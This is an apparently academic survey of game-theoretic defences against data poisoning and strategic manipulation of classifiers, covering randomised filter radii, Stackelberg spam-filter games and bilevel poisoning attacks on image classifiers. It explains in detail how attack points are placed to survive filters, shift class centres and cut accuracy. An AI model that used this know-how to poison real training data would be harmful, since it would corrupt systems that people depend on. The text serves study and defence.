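With two radii, the procedure produced a lenient filter that removes 5.8% of the points and a strict one that removes 15.7%. The defender uses the lenient filter 51.2% of the time and the strict one 48.8% of the time. A point at the outer boundary survives only the lenient filter, so it must do about 1.95 times (1/0.512) as much damage as a point at the inner boundary for the two to have the same expected damage. The table sets the damage from an inner point to 1.

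| Position of the attack point | Damage under the lenient filter | Damage under the strict filter | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer boundary | 1.95 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Inner boundary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The attacker gains nothing by placing points between the two boundaries. Like points at the outer boundary, they survive only the lenient filter, but they do less damage.

The expected damage is the same as if the defender always used the strict filter. But the defender now uses it only about half the time, so the average share of points removed falls from 15.7% to 10.6%. The possibility of facing the strict filter makes the outer boundary unattractive to the attacker, even when the defender isn't using that filter.

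Ou and Samavi tested the mixtures on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails. They trained a support vector machine on 3,220 of them, and the attacker controlled 20% of the training data. Accuracy was 85.6% with two radii and 86.1% with three, and adding more made little difference. In a master's thesis that extends the work, *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, Ou (2020) reports that the best fixed filter removed 20% of the points and reached 84.8% accuracy.

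The gain of 1.3 percentage points amounts to 18 of the 1,381 test emails. Sampling error on a test set this size is about one percentage point, though testing both defences on the same emails makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Ou also seems to have tried fixed filters only in steps of ten percentage points, while the procedure could place its radii anywhere. A fixed filter that removed 14% or 17% might have closed part of the gap.

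The three-radius mixture also doesn't fit the two-radius one. It uses filters that remove 5.8%, 9.4% and 16.3% of the points, each about a third of the time. By the equal-profit condition, a point at the 9.4% boundary does half as much damage as one at the 5.8% boundary, and a point at the 16.3% boundary does a third as much. The two-radius mixture implies that a point at the 15.7% boundary does 51% as much damage as one at the 5.8% boundary. Damage would then be slightly higher at 15.7% than at 9.4%, although the filter is stricter, and would fall by about a third between 15.7% and 16.3%. The two mixtures therefore can't both be exact solutions for the same damage curve.

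### What the calculation assumes

The model adds the damage from attack points to the damage from filtering, as if neither affected the other. Ou's experiments suggest that they interact. Without an attack, one of the filters in the thesis hardly reduced accuracy on the spam data, even when it removed a large share of the emails. Under attack, accuracy fell sharply once the filter removed more than half. The attack points sat inside the filter's boundary, so the filter deleted only honest emails. If 20 of 100 training points are attack points and the filter deletes half of the other 80, the poison rate rises from 20% to 33%. The model assumes that tightening the filter makes the surviving attack points less harmful, but it can make them more harmful.

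The game also assumes that the attacker can't move the centre. Ou and Samavi argue that a centre computed from medians, for example, shifts little when attack points are few. Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that used ordinary averages and limited both a point's distance from its class centre and its position along the line between the two centres. They added 30 attack points for every 100 clean images of 1s and 7s. With the true centres, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%. With centres computed from the poisoned data, the error reached 40%. The attack points shifted the average of their own class, which rotated the line between the centres and let the points sit far beyond the other class. The filter still worked with no more than five attack points per 100 clean ones. In most of the thesis, Ou avoids the problem by computing the centres from clean data collected before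 the model goes into use.

Even a correct centre helps only if distance from it distinguishes attack points from clean ones. Against a filter that used the true centres, Steinhardt and colleagues still raised the error on film reviews from 12% to 23% by adding three attack points per 100 clean reviews. The reviews had nearly 90,000 features, many of them irrelevant, which left room for harmful points inside the filter. The researchers also proved approximate upper limits on the harm that any attack on a fixed filter could do. *Witches' Brew* (2020), the paper that introduced Gradient Matching, reports an even weaker result for outlier filtering on CIFAR-10. When the filter deleted 500 images, 248 of them were attack points, compared with an expected 200 for random deletion. If distance from the centre is such a poor guide to damage, choosing the radius well can't help much.

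The defender also needs the two curves. Ou and Samavi measured them by attacking their own model at each filter setting, on the same dataset they then used to test the mixture. A defender can measure the curves this way before deploying a model, but a real attacker may use a different number of points or have another goal. If the goal is unknown, the game may no longer be zero-sum, and Ou does not analyse that case.

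Finally, the defender has to keep the draw secret. In the two-filter example, if the attacker could see the draw before placing the points, each point would do 1.95 units of damage 51.2% of the time and 1 unit otherwise, an average of 1.49 instead of 1. Knowing only the probabilities gives no such advantage in a zero-sum game. The defender can keep the draw secret by making it after the data has arrived.

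Secrecy doesn't remove the risk in any single draw. If the attacker puts every point at the outer boundary, there is a 51.2% chance that they all survive; otherwise the filter removes them all. A company that trains one model gets one of these outcomes, not the average. Regular retraining brings the overall result closer to the average but turns the problem into a game over many rounds, which *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (2024) models.

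### Other filters and other data

Ou repeated the comparison with a filter based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. This filter draws an ellipsoid around each class instead of a sphere, so it is stricter in directions where honest points vary little. In the main experiments, the defender had clean data from the start, and the attacker added points to later batches until they made up 20% of all training data. The score was the accuracy minus 0.2 points for every 1% of honest data removed. Each cell below gives the mixture's figure, then the best fixed filter's. The last column is recalculated from the two columns after the filter's name.

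| Filter and data | Accuracy (%) | Honest points removed (%) | Reported score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, spam | 82.7, 83.5 | 0.9, 8.7 | 82.6, 81.8 | 82.5, 81.8 |
| Distance, digits | 92.8, 91.5 | 10.6, 0.0 | 91.8, 91.5 | 90.7, 91.5 |
| PCA, spam | 87.3, 88.8 | 5.0, 8.7 | 86.3, 86.2 | 86.3, 87.1 |
| PCA, digits | 98.9, 99.5 | 14.6, 19.9 | 96.0, 95.5 | 96.0, 95.5 |

The mixture has the higher reported score in all four cases, but in two of them that score doesn't follow from the other figures, and the fixed filter scores higher after recalculation. The thesis may contain a misprint in the share of points removed, since the mixture for the digits should remove about 5% of the points on average, not 10.6%. In the two consistent cases, the fixed filter gave the higher accuracy, and the mixture scored higher only because it deleted less honest data. The result therefore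 depends on the penalty of 0.2 points for deleting honest data, which Ou chose as an example.

Without clean starting data, accuracy on the spam data was 84.8% with the best fixed distance filter and 86.1% with the mixture. With the PCA filter, it was 88.3% and 88.8%. Changing the shape of the fixed filter raised accuracy by 3.5 points, while randomising the radius added 1.3 points for the distance filter and 0.5 for the PCA filter. Wang and colleagues also found large differences between filters, and the most effective one in their tests limited only a point's position along the line between the two class centres.

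The thesis includes an example of the supposedly rare pure equilibrium. The defender has no reason to randomise when a filter separates attack points from honest ones well enough. On the digits, again without clean starting data, a PCA filter that removed 30% of the points left the attacker almost nothing to gain and barely reduced accuracy, so the procedure returned that single filter instead of a mixture. It also returned a single setting for a filter that removes points with a high loss under a classifier trained on clean data, and that setting removed 9% of the honest emails and 0.6% of the honest digits.

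Ou warns that no choice of radius will make an unsuitable filter work. For example, if one class contains pictures of cats and the other contains pictures without cats, the second class varies so widely that almost any attack point fits inside it.

### Equilibria derived but not tested

Related work on sensors supports using a random threshold, but only under certain conditions. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) derives a condition under which switching at random between detection thresholds is an equilibrium, and its numerical experiments agree with the theory. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes an earlier model in which the defender only has to keep false alarms below a fixed limit, so one strategy is best whatever the attacker does. The radius game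 has no such strategy because the defender must weigh the loss of honest data against the damage from poisoned points.

Some defences use the term "equilibrium" more loosely. *Modeling by topological data analysis and game theory for analyzing data poisoning* (Ferrara, 2025) describes a defence based on a Nash equilibrium, against an attacker who tries to distort the overall shape of the data, such as its clusters and loops. The algorithm finds the best attack on the current defence, adjusts the defence slightly, and repeats. It detected poisoning with an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.73 for statistical outlier detection. The proof that an equilibrium exists relies on assumptions about the players' options and payoffs, and the paper doesn't prove that the algorithm reaches it. The algorithm also returns a single setting. In the radius game, players who took turns like this could keep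 changing their choices in response to each other indefinitely.

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, randomise whether to filter at all. In their setting, vehicles jointly train a model to recognise false safety messages, and the attacker alters some of the honest messages to resemble false ones. The filter combines five signs of tampering, including the labels of a message's 11 nearest neighbours, and relabels or removes the suspects. Let *r*_A be the attack's success rate without the filter and *r*_D its success rate with it, and let *c*_A and *c*_D be the costs of attacking and defending. If attacking pays only when there is no filter, and filtering costs less than the harm it prevents, the equilibrium is mixed:

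$$\Pr(\text{attack}) = \frac{c_D}{r_A - r_D}, \qquad \Pr(\text{defend}) = \frac{r_A - c_A}{r_A - r_D}.$$

Suppose the attack succeeds 80% of the time without the filter and 20% with it, and that attacking costs 0.5 and filtering costs 0.15. The attacker then attacks a quarter of the time, the defender filters half the time, and the defender's expected loss is 0.2. Sagduyu and colleagues measured the success rates in experiments, but they treated the costs as free parameters and did not test the mixed strategy.

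The game is not zero-sum because both players have their own costs, so the order of moves matters. In the same example, a defender who visibly commits to filtering slightly more than half the time makes attacking unprofitable. A rational attacker then won't attack, and the defender's only loss is the cost of filtering, about 0.075 instead of 0.2. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves that, in a game between an intruder and a network's defender, committing to a mixed strategy never leaves the defender worse off than the simultaneous equilibrium. The defender has to know the attacker's costs to use this advantage, as in any Stackelberg game.

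## Training a model when the attacker will react to it

When a filter blocks a spammer's emails, the spammer rewrites them. Even if the filter learnt from clean data, the emails it now receives no longer resemble that data. Before deploying a model, a learner can prepare for this by considering how senders will respond to it. In games that model this situation, the learner commits to a model first, and the attacker then changes future data in response.

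This manipulation happens after deployment, and it becomes data poisoning only when the learner collects the changed data and retrains on them. Several papers blur the difference by describing the attacker as changing "training data", although the attacker in their models acts after seeing the finished predictor. They describe it this way because the learner has no future emails to study and instead works out how senders would have rewritten the old ones.

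### One email and one weight

Suppose a filter gives an email the score *wx*, where *x* measures how much the wording resembles spam and *w* is a weight the learner chooses. The email is spam, and the learner aims to give it a score of 1. The sender starts at *x* = 1 and prefers a low score, but rewriting weakens the message. If the penalty for rewriting is 1.5(1 − *x*)², the sender minimises *wx* + 1.5(1 − *x*)². The minimum is at *x* = 1 − *w*/3, where the score is *w* − *w*²/3.

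| How the learner chooses | *w* | *x* | Score | Squared error | Sender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reaction | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 0.83 |
| Commits with foresight | 1.5 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/16 | 1.13 |
| Simultaneous equilibrium | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.50 |

A higher weight raises the score for a given wording but also gives the sender more reason to change the wording. At *w* = 1.5 the two effects cancel, so the learner can't get the score above 3/4.

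In the simultaneous game, the learner takes the wording as fixed, so its best weight is 1/*x*. No positive *x* gives an equilibrium, because the score never reaches 1 and the learner could always do better with a higher weight. The only equilibrium is *w* = 3 and *x* = 0, where the sender has removed everything the filter could detect and every weight gives the same error.

Commitment helps because it lets the learner account for how its choice affects the sender. It can't hurt here, since the learner could always commit to *w* = 3 and get the equilibrium result. As in the row-and-column game, the commitment has to be binding, because once the sender has moved to *x* = 1/2, the learner would gain by switching to *w* = 2.

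A learner that keeps retraining makes this switch unintentionally. Starting from *w* = 1, it receives an email with *x* = 2/3 and raises the weight to 1.5, which happens to be the best choice. It then receives *x* = 1/2 and raises the weight to 2, receives *x* = 1/3 and raises it to 3, and ends up with an error of 1. The sender's rewritten emails now determine the model, so the manipulation has become poisoning.

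Researchers also study this feedback as performative prediction, where deploying a model changes the data it has to predict. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats Stackelberg games as a special case, with the model as the leader's move and the new data distribution as the follower's reply.

### The learner's problem for a whole spam filter

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, extend this idea to a filter with many weights and emails. They combine all senders, honest and dishonest, into one player. With equal importance for every email, the learner's problem is

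$$\min_{w}\,\max_{\dot{x}}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_L(w^{\top}\dot{x}_i, y_i) + \frac{\rho_L}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \dot{x} \in \arg\min_{x'}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_S(w^{\top}x'_i, y_i) + \frac{\rho_S}{2}\lVert x'_i - x_i\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here *xᵢ* is one of *n* old emails, *ẋᵢ* is its rewritten version, and *yᵢ* is +1 for spam and −1 for ordinary mail. The learner's loss ℓ_L measures classification errors, and ρ_L sets the penalty on large weights. The sender's loss ℓ_S measures how unfavourable the filter's output is to the sender, and ρ_S sets the penalty for rewriting the email. This is again a bilevel problem, but now the learner's problem is the outer one and the attacker's problem is the constraint. When the attacker has several equally good responses, the "max" selects the one that is worst for the learner, as in a weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

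The game need not be zero-sum, because a spammer wants their own messages delivered and doesn't gain from the filter's mistakes on other people's mail. Brückner and Scheffer argue that a learner who assumes the worst possible attacker will often be too pessimistic.

They solve the problem by simplifying the sender's reply. Only a move along the direction of *w* changes an email's score, so any other change costs the sender something and gains nothing. If ℓ_S is smooth and convex, the best reply is

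$$\dot{x}_i = x_i + \tau_i w, \qquad \tau_i = -\frac{1}{\rho_S}\,\ell_S'\big(w^{\top}x_i + \tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2,\; y_i\big),$$

where ℓ_S′ is the derivative of the sender's loss with respect to the score. The learner now needs one unknown number τᵢ per email instead of a complete rewritten email, and one equation per email replaces the whole inner problem. A standard solver then adjusts *w* and all the τᵢ together. It finds a local optimum, which may not be the best one overall.

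The simplification requires that the sender can set each feature to any value. A real email either contains a word or doesn't, but in the model a sender can remove 0.3 of a word.

Brückner and Scheffer try three losses for the sender:

- With a linear loss, ℓ_S is the score itself. Every email moves by −*w*/ρ_S, as in the one-email example, where ρ_S is 3. If the learner uses the hinge loss, the game reduces to a support vector machine that demands a wider margin for spam than for ordinary mail.
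- With a logistic loss, log(1 + *e*ᶻ) for a score *z*, a sender whose email already passes easily has almost no reason to change it.
- With a worst-case loss, the sender gains whatever the learner loses. The formula for τᵢ no longer applies, because the learner's loss and its negative can't both be convex unless they are linear.

In a test with the logistic loss and a small penalty for rewriting emails, the model predicted that senders would add 14.6 words to the average spam email and delete 17.6. For ordinary emails, it predicted 1.4 additions and 1.6 deletions. The difference seems realistic, since most honest senders don't write with a spam filter in mind.

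### When neither side sees the other's move

*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) uses nearly the same cost functions but has both players move at once. A Nash equilibrium is useful to the learner only if it is unique. If there are two, the learner may prepare for one while the sender plays the other, and both can then do arbitrarily badly.

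An equilibrium exists if both losses are convex and twice differentiable, the penalties are strongly convex, and each player chooses from a bounded, closed and convex set. Brückner and colleagues prove that it is also unique under three further conditions:

1. The two losses have the same second derivative at every score.
2. The two penalties are strong enough in combination. With logistic losses and equally important emails, it is enough that ρ_L × ρ_S is at least 1.
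3. Either both players give each email the same importance, or the cost of rewriting one email doesn't depend on how the sender rewrites the others.

Under the second condition, the learner needs a stronger penalty on large weights when senders can rewrite easily, because ρ_S is then small. The one-email example has no such penalty. It also violates the first condition, because the learner's squared error is curved and the sender's loss is a straight line. Its equilibrium is still unique, but its very high error is a poor guide to the error in games that meet the conditions.

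This analysis produces two classifiers. Nash logistic regression uses logistic losses for both players, and the Nash support vector machine replaces the hinge loss, which has a sharp corner, with a smooth, twice-differentiable curve. When the conditions held, two algorithms started from random points always reached the same equilibrium. They still did so when ρ_L × ρ_S was a quarter of the required value, but with larger violations some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

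### Spam filters tested on later email

Both papers use the same four email collections, each with 75,000 to 170,000 messages. Brückner and Scheffer trained every filter on 200 spam and 200 ordinary messages from the oldest 4,000, repeated this 20 times, and tested on the later messages in chronological order. They divided the later messages of each collection into 20 blocks, which gives 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. They scored the filters by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table gives the number of statistically significant wins, then losses.

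| Opponent | Stackelberg, logistic loss | Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 69, 6 | 72, 0 |
| Logistic regression | 57, 5 | 72, 0 |
| Earlier worst-case classifier | 30, 18 | 40, 6 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case loss | 48, 9 | 57, 2 |
| Stackelberg, linear loss | 23, 10 | 33, 17 |
| Each other | 16, 14 | 14, 16 |

Both game models clearly outperformed the ordinary classifiers, and modelling a self-interested sender worked better than assuming a worst-case one. Moving first brought no visible advantage. The Stackelberg filter narrowly outperformed the Nash filter in the direct comparison, but the Nash filter did better against every ordinary classifier.

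One reason may be that the spammers in these collections never saw any of the filters, since they wrote their emails years earlier, in response to other filters or for other reasons. The tests therefore measure how well a filter copes with email that changes over time, and a model that predicts the exact reply to its weights has little chance to benefit. On the collection that covered only about three months, most methods performed alike. The game models' advantage over ordinary classifiers also shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 3,200 emails, and they took much longer to train.

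Brückner and colleagues also simulated the attacker's reaction by rewriting emails according to the equilibrium. They compared ordinary and Nash logistic regression on the unchanged and rewritten emails. Each cell gives the F-measure of the ordinary filter, then of the Nash filter. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the probability of rewriting above which the Nash filter has the higher expected score.

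| Collection | Unchanged emails | Rewritten emails | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957, 0.924 | 0.912, 0.925 | 72% |
| Mailing lists | 0.987, 0.984 | 0.958, 0.976 | 14% |
| Private mail | 0.961, 0.944 | 0.903, 0.912 | 65% |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980, 0.979 | 0.955, 0.961 | 14% |

On two collections, the Nash filter does only slightly worse than the ordinary filter if senders don't rewrite their emails, and better if they do. On the other two, it is the better choice only if rewriting is more likely than not. These break-even probabilities of rewriting are probably too high, because the simulated senders played their equilibrium strategy, and senders who tailored their emails to the ordinary filter could have hurt it more.

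### Why the general problem is hard

The learner must solve the attacker's problem to evaluate even one set of weights. A small change in the weights can also make the attacker respond very differently, for instance by replacing a different word. The learner's error then jumps, and a gradient-based method can get stuck. Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently.

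Brückner and Scheffer avoid the jumps by assuming that the sender has a single best reply, which changes smoothly. Recent work drops this assumption. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues allow the attacker several equally good replies and train the model against the most harmful one. They report significantly better performance than the earlier approach. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) adds a limit on how far the meaning of a text may shift, measured by the cosine similarity between the original and rewritten versions. Without such a limit, the model could prepare for spam that no longer advertises anything. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) replaces the abrupt worst-case choice with a smooth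 one so that gradient methods apply, and includes spam classification among its tests.

### Squared losses make the game tractable

Another line of work restricts the losses instead. Consider an insurer who predicts each customer's costs from self-reported data. The true cost is *yᵢ*, and the customer would like the prediction to be *zᵢ*. If the insurer uses a linear predictor *w*, the customer reports the *x̂* that minimises

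$$(w^{\top}\hat{x} - z_i)^2 + \gamma\lVert \hat{x} - x_i\rVert^2,$$

where γ is the cost of misreporting. The prediction then becomes

$$\frac{w^{\top}x_i + \alpha z_i}{1+\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the one the customer wants. If the honest prediction is 10, the customer wants 6 and α is 1/3, the result is 9. Larger model weights raise α and give the customer more control, because a small lie then changes the prediction more.

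The insurer can substitute this formula into its own squared error, which removes the inner problem. The result is a non-convex fraction, but Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding showed in 2020 how to find its global minimum. Their method guesses the lowest achievable error, tests the guess by solving a semidefinite program (a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix), and narrows the range for the next guess. It typically solves about 30 of these programs.

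*Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proved that one semidefinite program is enough, then reduced it to a second-order cone program, a simpler type of convex problem. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the guessing method took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178 seconds and the cone program 0.37 seconds. The headline speed-up of more than 20,000 times excludes 0.41 seconds spent decomposing a matrix beforehand. Including that time reduces the speed-up to about 9,700 times.

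The matrix decomposition becomes the bottleneck when there are many features. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, remove it with a change of variables:

$$\tilde{w} = \frac{2w}{\sqrt{\gamma}\,(1+\alpha)}, \qquad \tilde{\alpha} = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha + 1}.$$

The new variables always satisfy ‖*w̃*‖² + α̃² = 1, so they lie on a sphere, and the fraction turns into an ordinary least-squares error:

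$$\min_{\tilde{w},\,\tilde{\alpha}}\; \Big\lVert \frac{\tilde{\alpha}}{2}z + \frac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{2}X\tilde{w} - \Big(y - \frac{z}{2}\Big)\Big\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\tilde{w}\rVert^2 + \tilde{\alpha}^2 = 1.$$

Here the rows of *X* are the original reports, and *y* and *z* list the true and desired values. With one feature, the sphere is a circle. Its lowest point represents a weight of zero, where reports have no effect, and its highest point represents an infinite weight, where customers dictate the prediction. A sphere isn't a convex set, but there are long-established methods for minimising a quadratic function on one. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the data.

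*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves the same problem by alternating between two easy steps. The first solves a system of linear equations whose matrix never changes, so the program factorises it only once. The second moves the result back onto the sphere, and a correction term gradually brings the results of the two steps into agreement. The table gives running times in seconds for data with 30,000 features, where one entry in 10,000 is nonzero.

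| Training examples | Cone program | Earlier sphere method | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 342.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 30,000 | 432.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 90,000 | 489.8 | 2.8 | 9.0 |

Most of the gain came from the sphere. The new algorithm is faster than the earlier one only in some settings, mainly when the data is sparse and has fewer examples than features.

The newer methods are faster but no more accurate, because all these methods find the same optimum. They still require linear predictors and squared losses, and the learner must know γ and the value of *zᵢ* for every training example. In one standard test, the researchers assumed that wine producers want a quality score of at least 6, or at least 8. A real insurer can guess which way customers want to move a prediction, but can hardly guess how far.

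### Attackers of unknown type

A learner that doesn't know which type of attacker it faces can list the possible types and assign each a probability. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the learner, as leader, commits to the strategy with the best expected result, given how each type will respond.

In the one-email example, suppose the sender reacts as before with probability one half and otherwise rewrites nothing. The best weight is then about 1.085, with an expected error of 0.051. Ignoring the reaction gives an expected error of 0.056, and preparing fully for it with *w* = 1.5 gives 0.156. Even a 50% chance of a reaction justifies only a small adjustment here, because a large one adds a lot of error when the sender doesn't react.

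Quadri (2024), in *Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers*, applies the idea to image classifiers. The attackers make small changes to the images that a finished network receives. The defender has ordinary networks, which are accurate on clean images, and networks retrained on altered images, which resist attacks better but are less accurate on clean ones. Since attacks don't always happen, the defender chooses a network at random, with probabilities *qᵢ* that maximise

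$$\sum_{t} p_t \sum_{i} q_i\, D^{t}_{i,\,j_t(q)}.$$

Here *p*ₜ is the probability of attacker type *t*, *j*ₜ(*q*) is the attack that this type prefers once it knows the probabilities *q*, and *D* is the accuracy of network *i* under that attack. A yes-or-no variable for each possible attack turns this into an integer program, which standard software can solve. The attacker types differ greatly in strength. An ordinary ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.24% to 10.24% as the attack grew stronger. The mixture therefore depends heavily on how likely the defender thinks a strong attacker is.

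A defender who has no basis for assigning probabilities to types of attacker can prepare for the worst type instead. In *Optimal Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, Alfeld, Barford and Zhu consider a forecaster who knows how much an attacker can change the data but not what the attacker wants. They represent all possible attackers by one who tries to move the forecast as far as possible. This worst case is easy to calculate for a linear model, because a given change to the input shifts the forecast by the same amount whatever the original input was.

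Their forecaster used the last five days' prices to predict the next seven and could verify one of those five prices. On ten futures markets, verifying the best day cut the worst-case loss by between 78% and just over 97%. The best day to verify was always the most recent one in these markets, but in only about 49% of 10,000 randomly generated models, so a defender should calculate which day is best instead of assuming it is the latest. The loss reductions are for the theoretical worst case, and an attacker with a particular goal might do much less damage.

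### Attackers who know less or reply badly

*Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) states that security games usually assume attackers observe both the true situation and the defender's committed strategy. Brückner and colleagues consider this too pessimistic for spam and credit-card fraud, because companies don't publish full details of their defences. But Brückner and Scheffer note that a spammer can probe a filter by sending test messages. Probing reveals some of what the filter does, but probably not enough for the spammer to calculate an exact best reply.

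In a zero-sum game this wouldn't matter, because a mistake by the attacker can only help a defender who has prepared for the best reply. In other games, the mistake can help or hurt the defender. If the sender in the one-email example can't see the weight and guesses that it is 1, they rewrite the email to *x* = 2/3. A learner who chose a weight of 1.5 then gets a score of 1 and no error. But if the sender doesn't react, the same weight gives a score of 1.5 and an error of 0.25, while a learner who ignored the game would have made no error.

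Misjudging the sender's costs is just as risky. The table compares the two weights when the learner assumes a rewriting cost of 1.5(1 − *x*)² but the true cost differs.

| True cost of rewriting | Error with *w* = 1 | Error with *w* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| So high that the sender never rewrites | 0 | 0.250 |
| Twice the assumed cost | 0.028 | 0.016 |
| As assumed | 0.111 | 0.063 |
| Half the assumed cost | 0.444 | 1.000 |

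Anticipating the attacker's reaction helps when the learner estimates the difficulty of rewriting roughly correctly or somewhat too low, but does more harm than good when rewriting is much easier than the learner assumed. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate this difficulty for real email from the newest part of their training data, but changing the estimate barely affected the filter's performance on that data, so they settled on fixed values. Emails sent before a filter is deployed contain little information about how senders will respond to it. Once senders do respond, the learner has to decide whether to train on the new emails.

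## Training on data the attacker has already poisoned

When a learner retrains on emails that spammers have already rewritten, the spammers have moved first. An attacker who expects the retraining can choose the data for its effect on the retrained model. Such an attacker is the leader of the Stackelberg game and the learner is the follower, as in the bilevel problem that defines poisoning.

Liu and Chawla described an early game of this kind in *A Game Theoretical Model for Adversarial Learning* (2009). Lu, Kamath and Yu, in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), describe it as a game in which the attacker alters the whole training set and the learner then fits a linear classifier to it. Most poisoners can only add a small share of points to data they can't change. Suppose a learner estimates a number by averaging nine honest values whose mean is 0. An attacker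 who can change all nine can move the estimate to 0.5 by raising each value by only 0.5. An attacker who can only add one point has to place it at 5 to get the same result.

### Following the effect through the learner's solution

An attacker usually improves an attack point in small steps, each in the direction that raises the learner's validation loss. The point affects that loss only through the trained model, so an attacker who holds the model fixed gets a gradient of zero and can't tell which way to move the point.

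Let *x* be the attack points, *w* the learner's parameters, *f* the training loss and ℓ the validation loss. After training, the gradient of *f* with respect to *w* is zero. It must still be zero after the attacker moves *x* slightly and the learner retrains, and this condition determines how far *w* moves:

$$\frac{dw}{dx} = -\big(\nabla^2_{ww} f\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{wx} f.$$

Multiplying by the slope of the validation loss gives the total gradient, the change in the attacker's payoff once the learner has responded:

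$$\frac{d\ell}{dx} = \Big(\frac{dw}{dx}\Big)^{\top}\nabla_w \ell.$$

In the averaging example, the learner minimises half the sum of the squared errors over ten points. The second derivative with respect to *w* is 10, because each point contributes 1, and the mixed derivative with respect to *w* and the attack point is −1. The estimate therefore moves by 1/10 for each unit that the attack point moves. With the attack point at 5, the estimate is 0.5. If the attacker's payoff is half the squared error of the estimate, its slope with respect to the estimate is 0.5, and the total gradient with respect to the attack point is 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.05.

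For a neural network, the matrix of second derivatives is far too large to invert. Lu and colleagues instead solve the corresponding linear equations step by step, which only requires multiplying the matrix by vectors. They also train a second network to produce all the attack points at once, so the running time doesn't grow with the number of points.

The attack barely works if the search for attack points ignores the learner's response. When Lu and colleagues kept the learner's model fixed during the search, adding three attack points per 100 clean images lowered a fully connected network's accuracy on handwritten digits by 0.02 percentage points. When the learner took 20 training steps after each attack step, accuracy fell by 1.50 points.

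The game is not zero-sum, because the learner minimises its training loss while the attacker raises the loss on other data. Lu and colleagues also tried a zero-sum version, in which the attacker raises the training loss itself. This attack slightly improved the accuracy of both networks they tested on digits. An attacker can raise the training loss by adding points that no model could fit, but those points needn't affect predictions on ordinary images.

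### How much damage a small share of points can do

The 2022 attack suggested that neural networks are hard to poison indiscriminately. It lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network (a standard type of image network) on the digits by 1.1 points, compared with less than 0.1 for earlier attacks. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023), by the same authors, presents a much stronger attack called Gradient Canceling. The attacker first picks a set of harmful parameters by altering a trained model directly, then looks for attack points that would lead the learner to those parameters.

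The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points, first for the 2022 attack and then for the 2023 attack. The poison rate is the number of attack points divided by the number of clean points, so at 100% the attack points make up half the training set.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.4% | 2.8, 23.0 | 4.0, 63.8 | 9.0, 67.0 |
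| Convolutional network, digits | 99.1% | 1.1, 9.6 | 1.3, 20.1 | 4.8, 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 5.5, 13.7 | 6.3, 16.4 | 17.2, 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, Tiny ImageNet | 66.7% | 4.4, 13.2 | 6.5, 16.1 | 14.3, 20.2 |

The small losses in 2022 were therefore due more to a weak search for attack points than to a robust learner. The 2022 results already hinted at this, since logistic regression lost 3.2 points to attack points designed against the convolutional network but only 2.8 to those designed against logistic regression itself.

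Part of the new attack's strength came from images with impossible pixel values. When the attacker had to keep pixel values within the range of the clean data, the losses at 3% fell from about 23 to 11.3 points for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. A simple range check therefore removes around half the damage in the first case and over a third in the second. A defender with clean test data would also notice a loss of this size before deployment.

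Lu and colleagues also proved a limit on what attack points can achieve. In logistic regression, training ends where the pulls of all the points on the parameters cancel out. Suppose the attacker wants the learner to end at harmful parameters *w*, and the clean data pulls away from *w* with an average strength *c*, measured along *w*. The attack points have to pull back equally hard. A point with label *y* and features *x* pulls back with strength

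$$\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}, \qquad t = y\,w^{\top}x.$$

This is largest at *t* ≈ 1.28, where it equals about 0.278. A more extreme point has less effect because the harmful model already fits it well. The attacker therefore needs at least *c*/0.278 attack points per clean point. If *c* is 0.0278, no attack with a poison rate below 10% can produce exactly those parameters.

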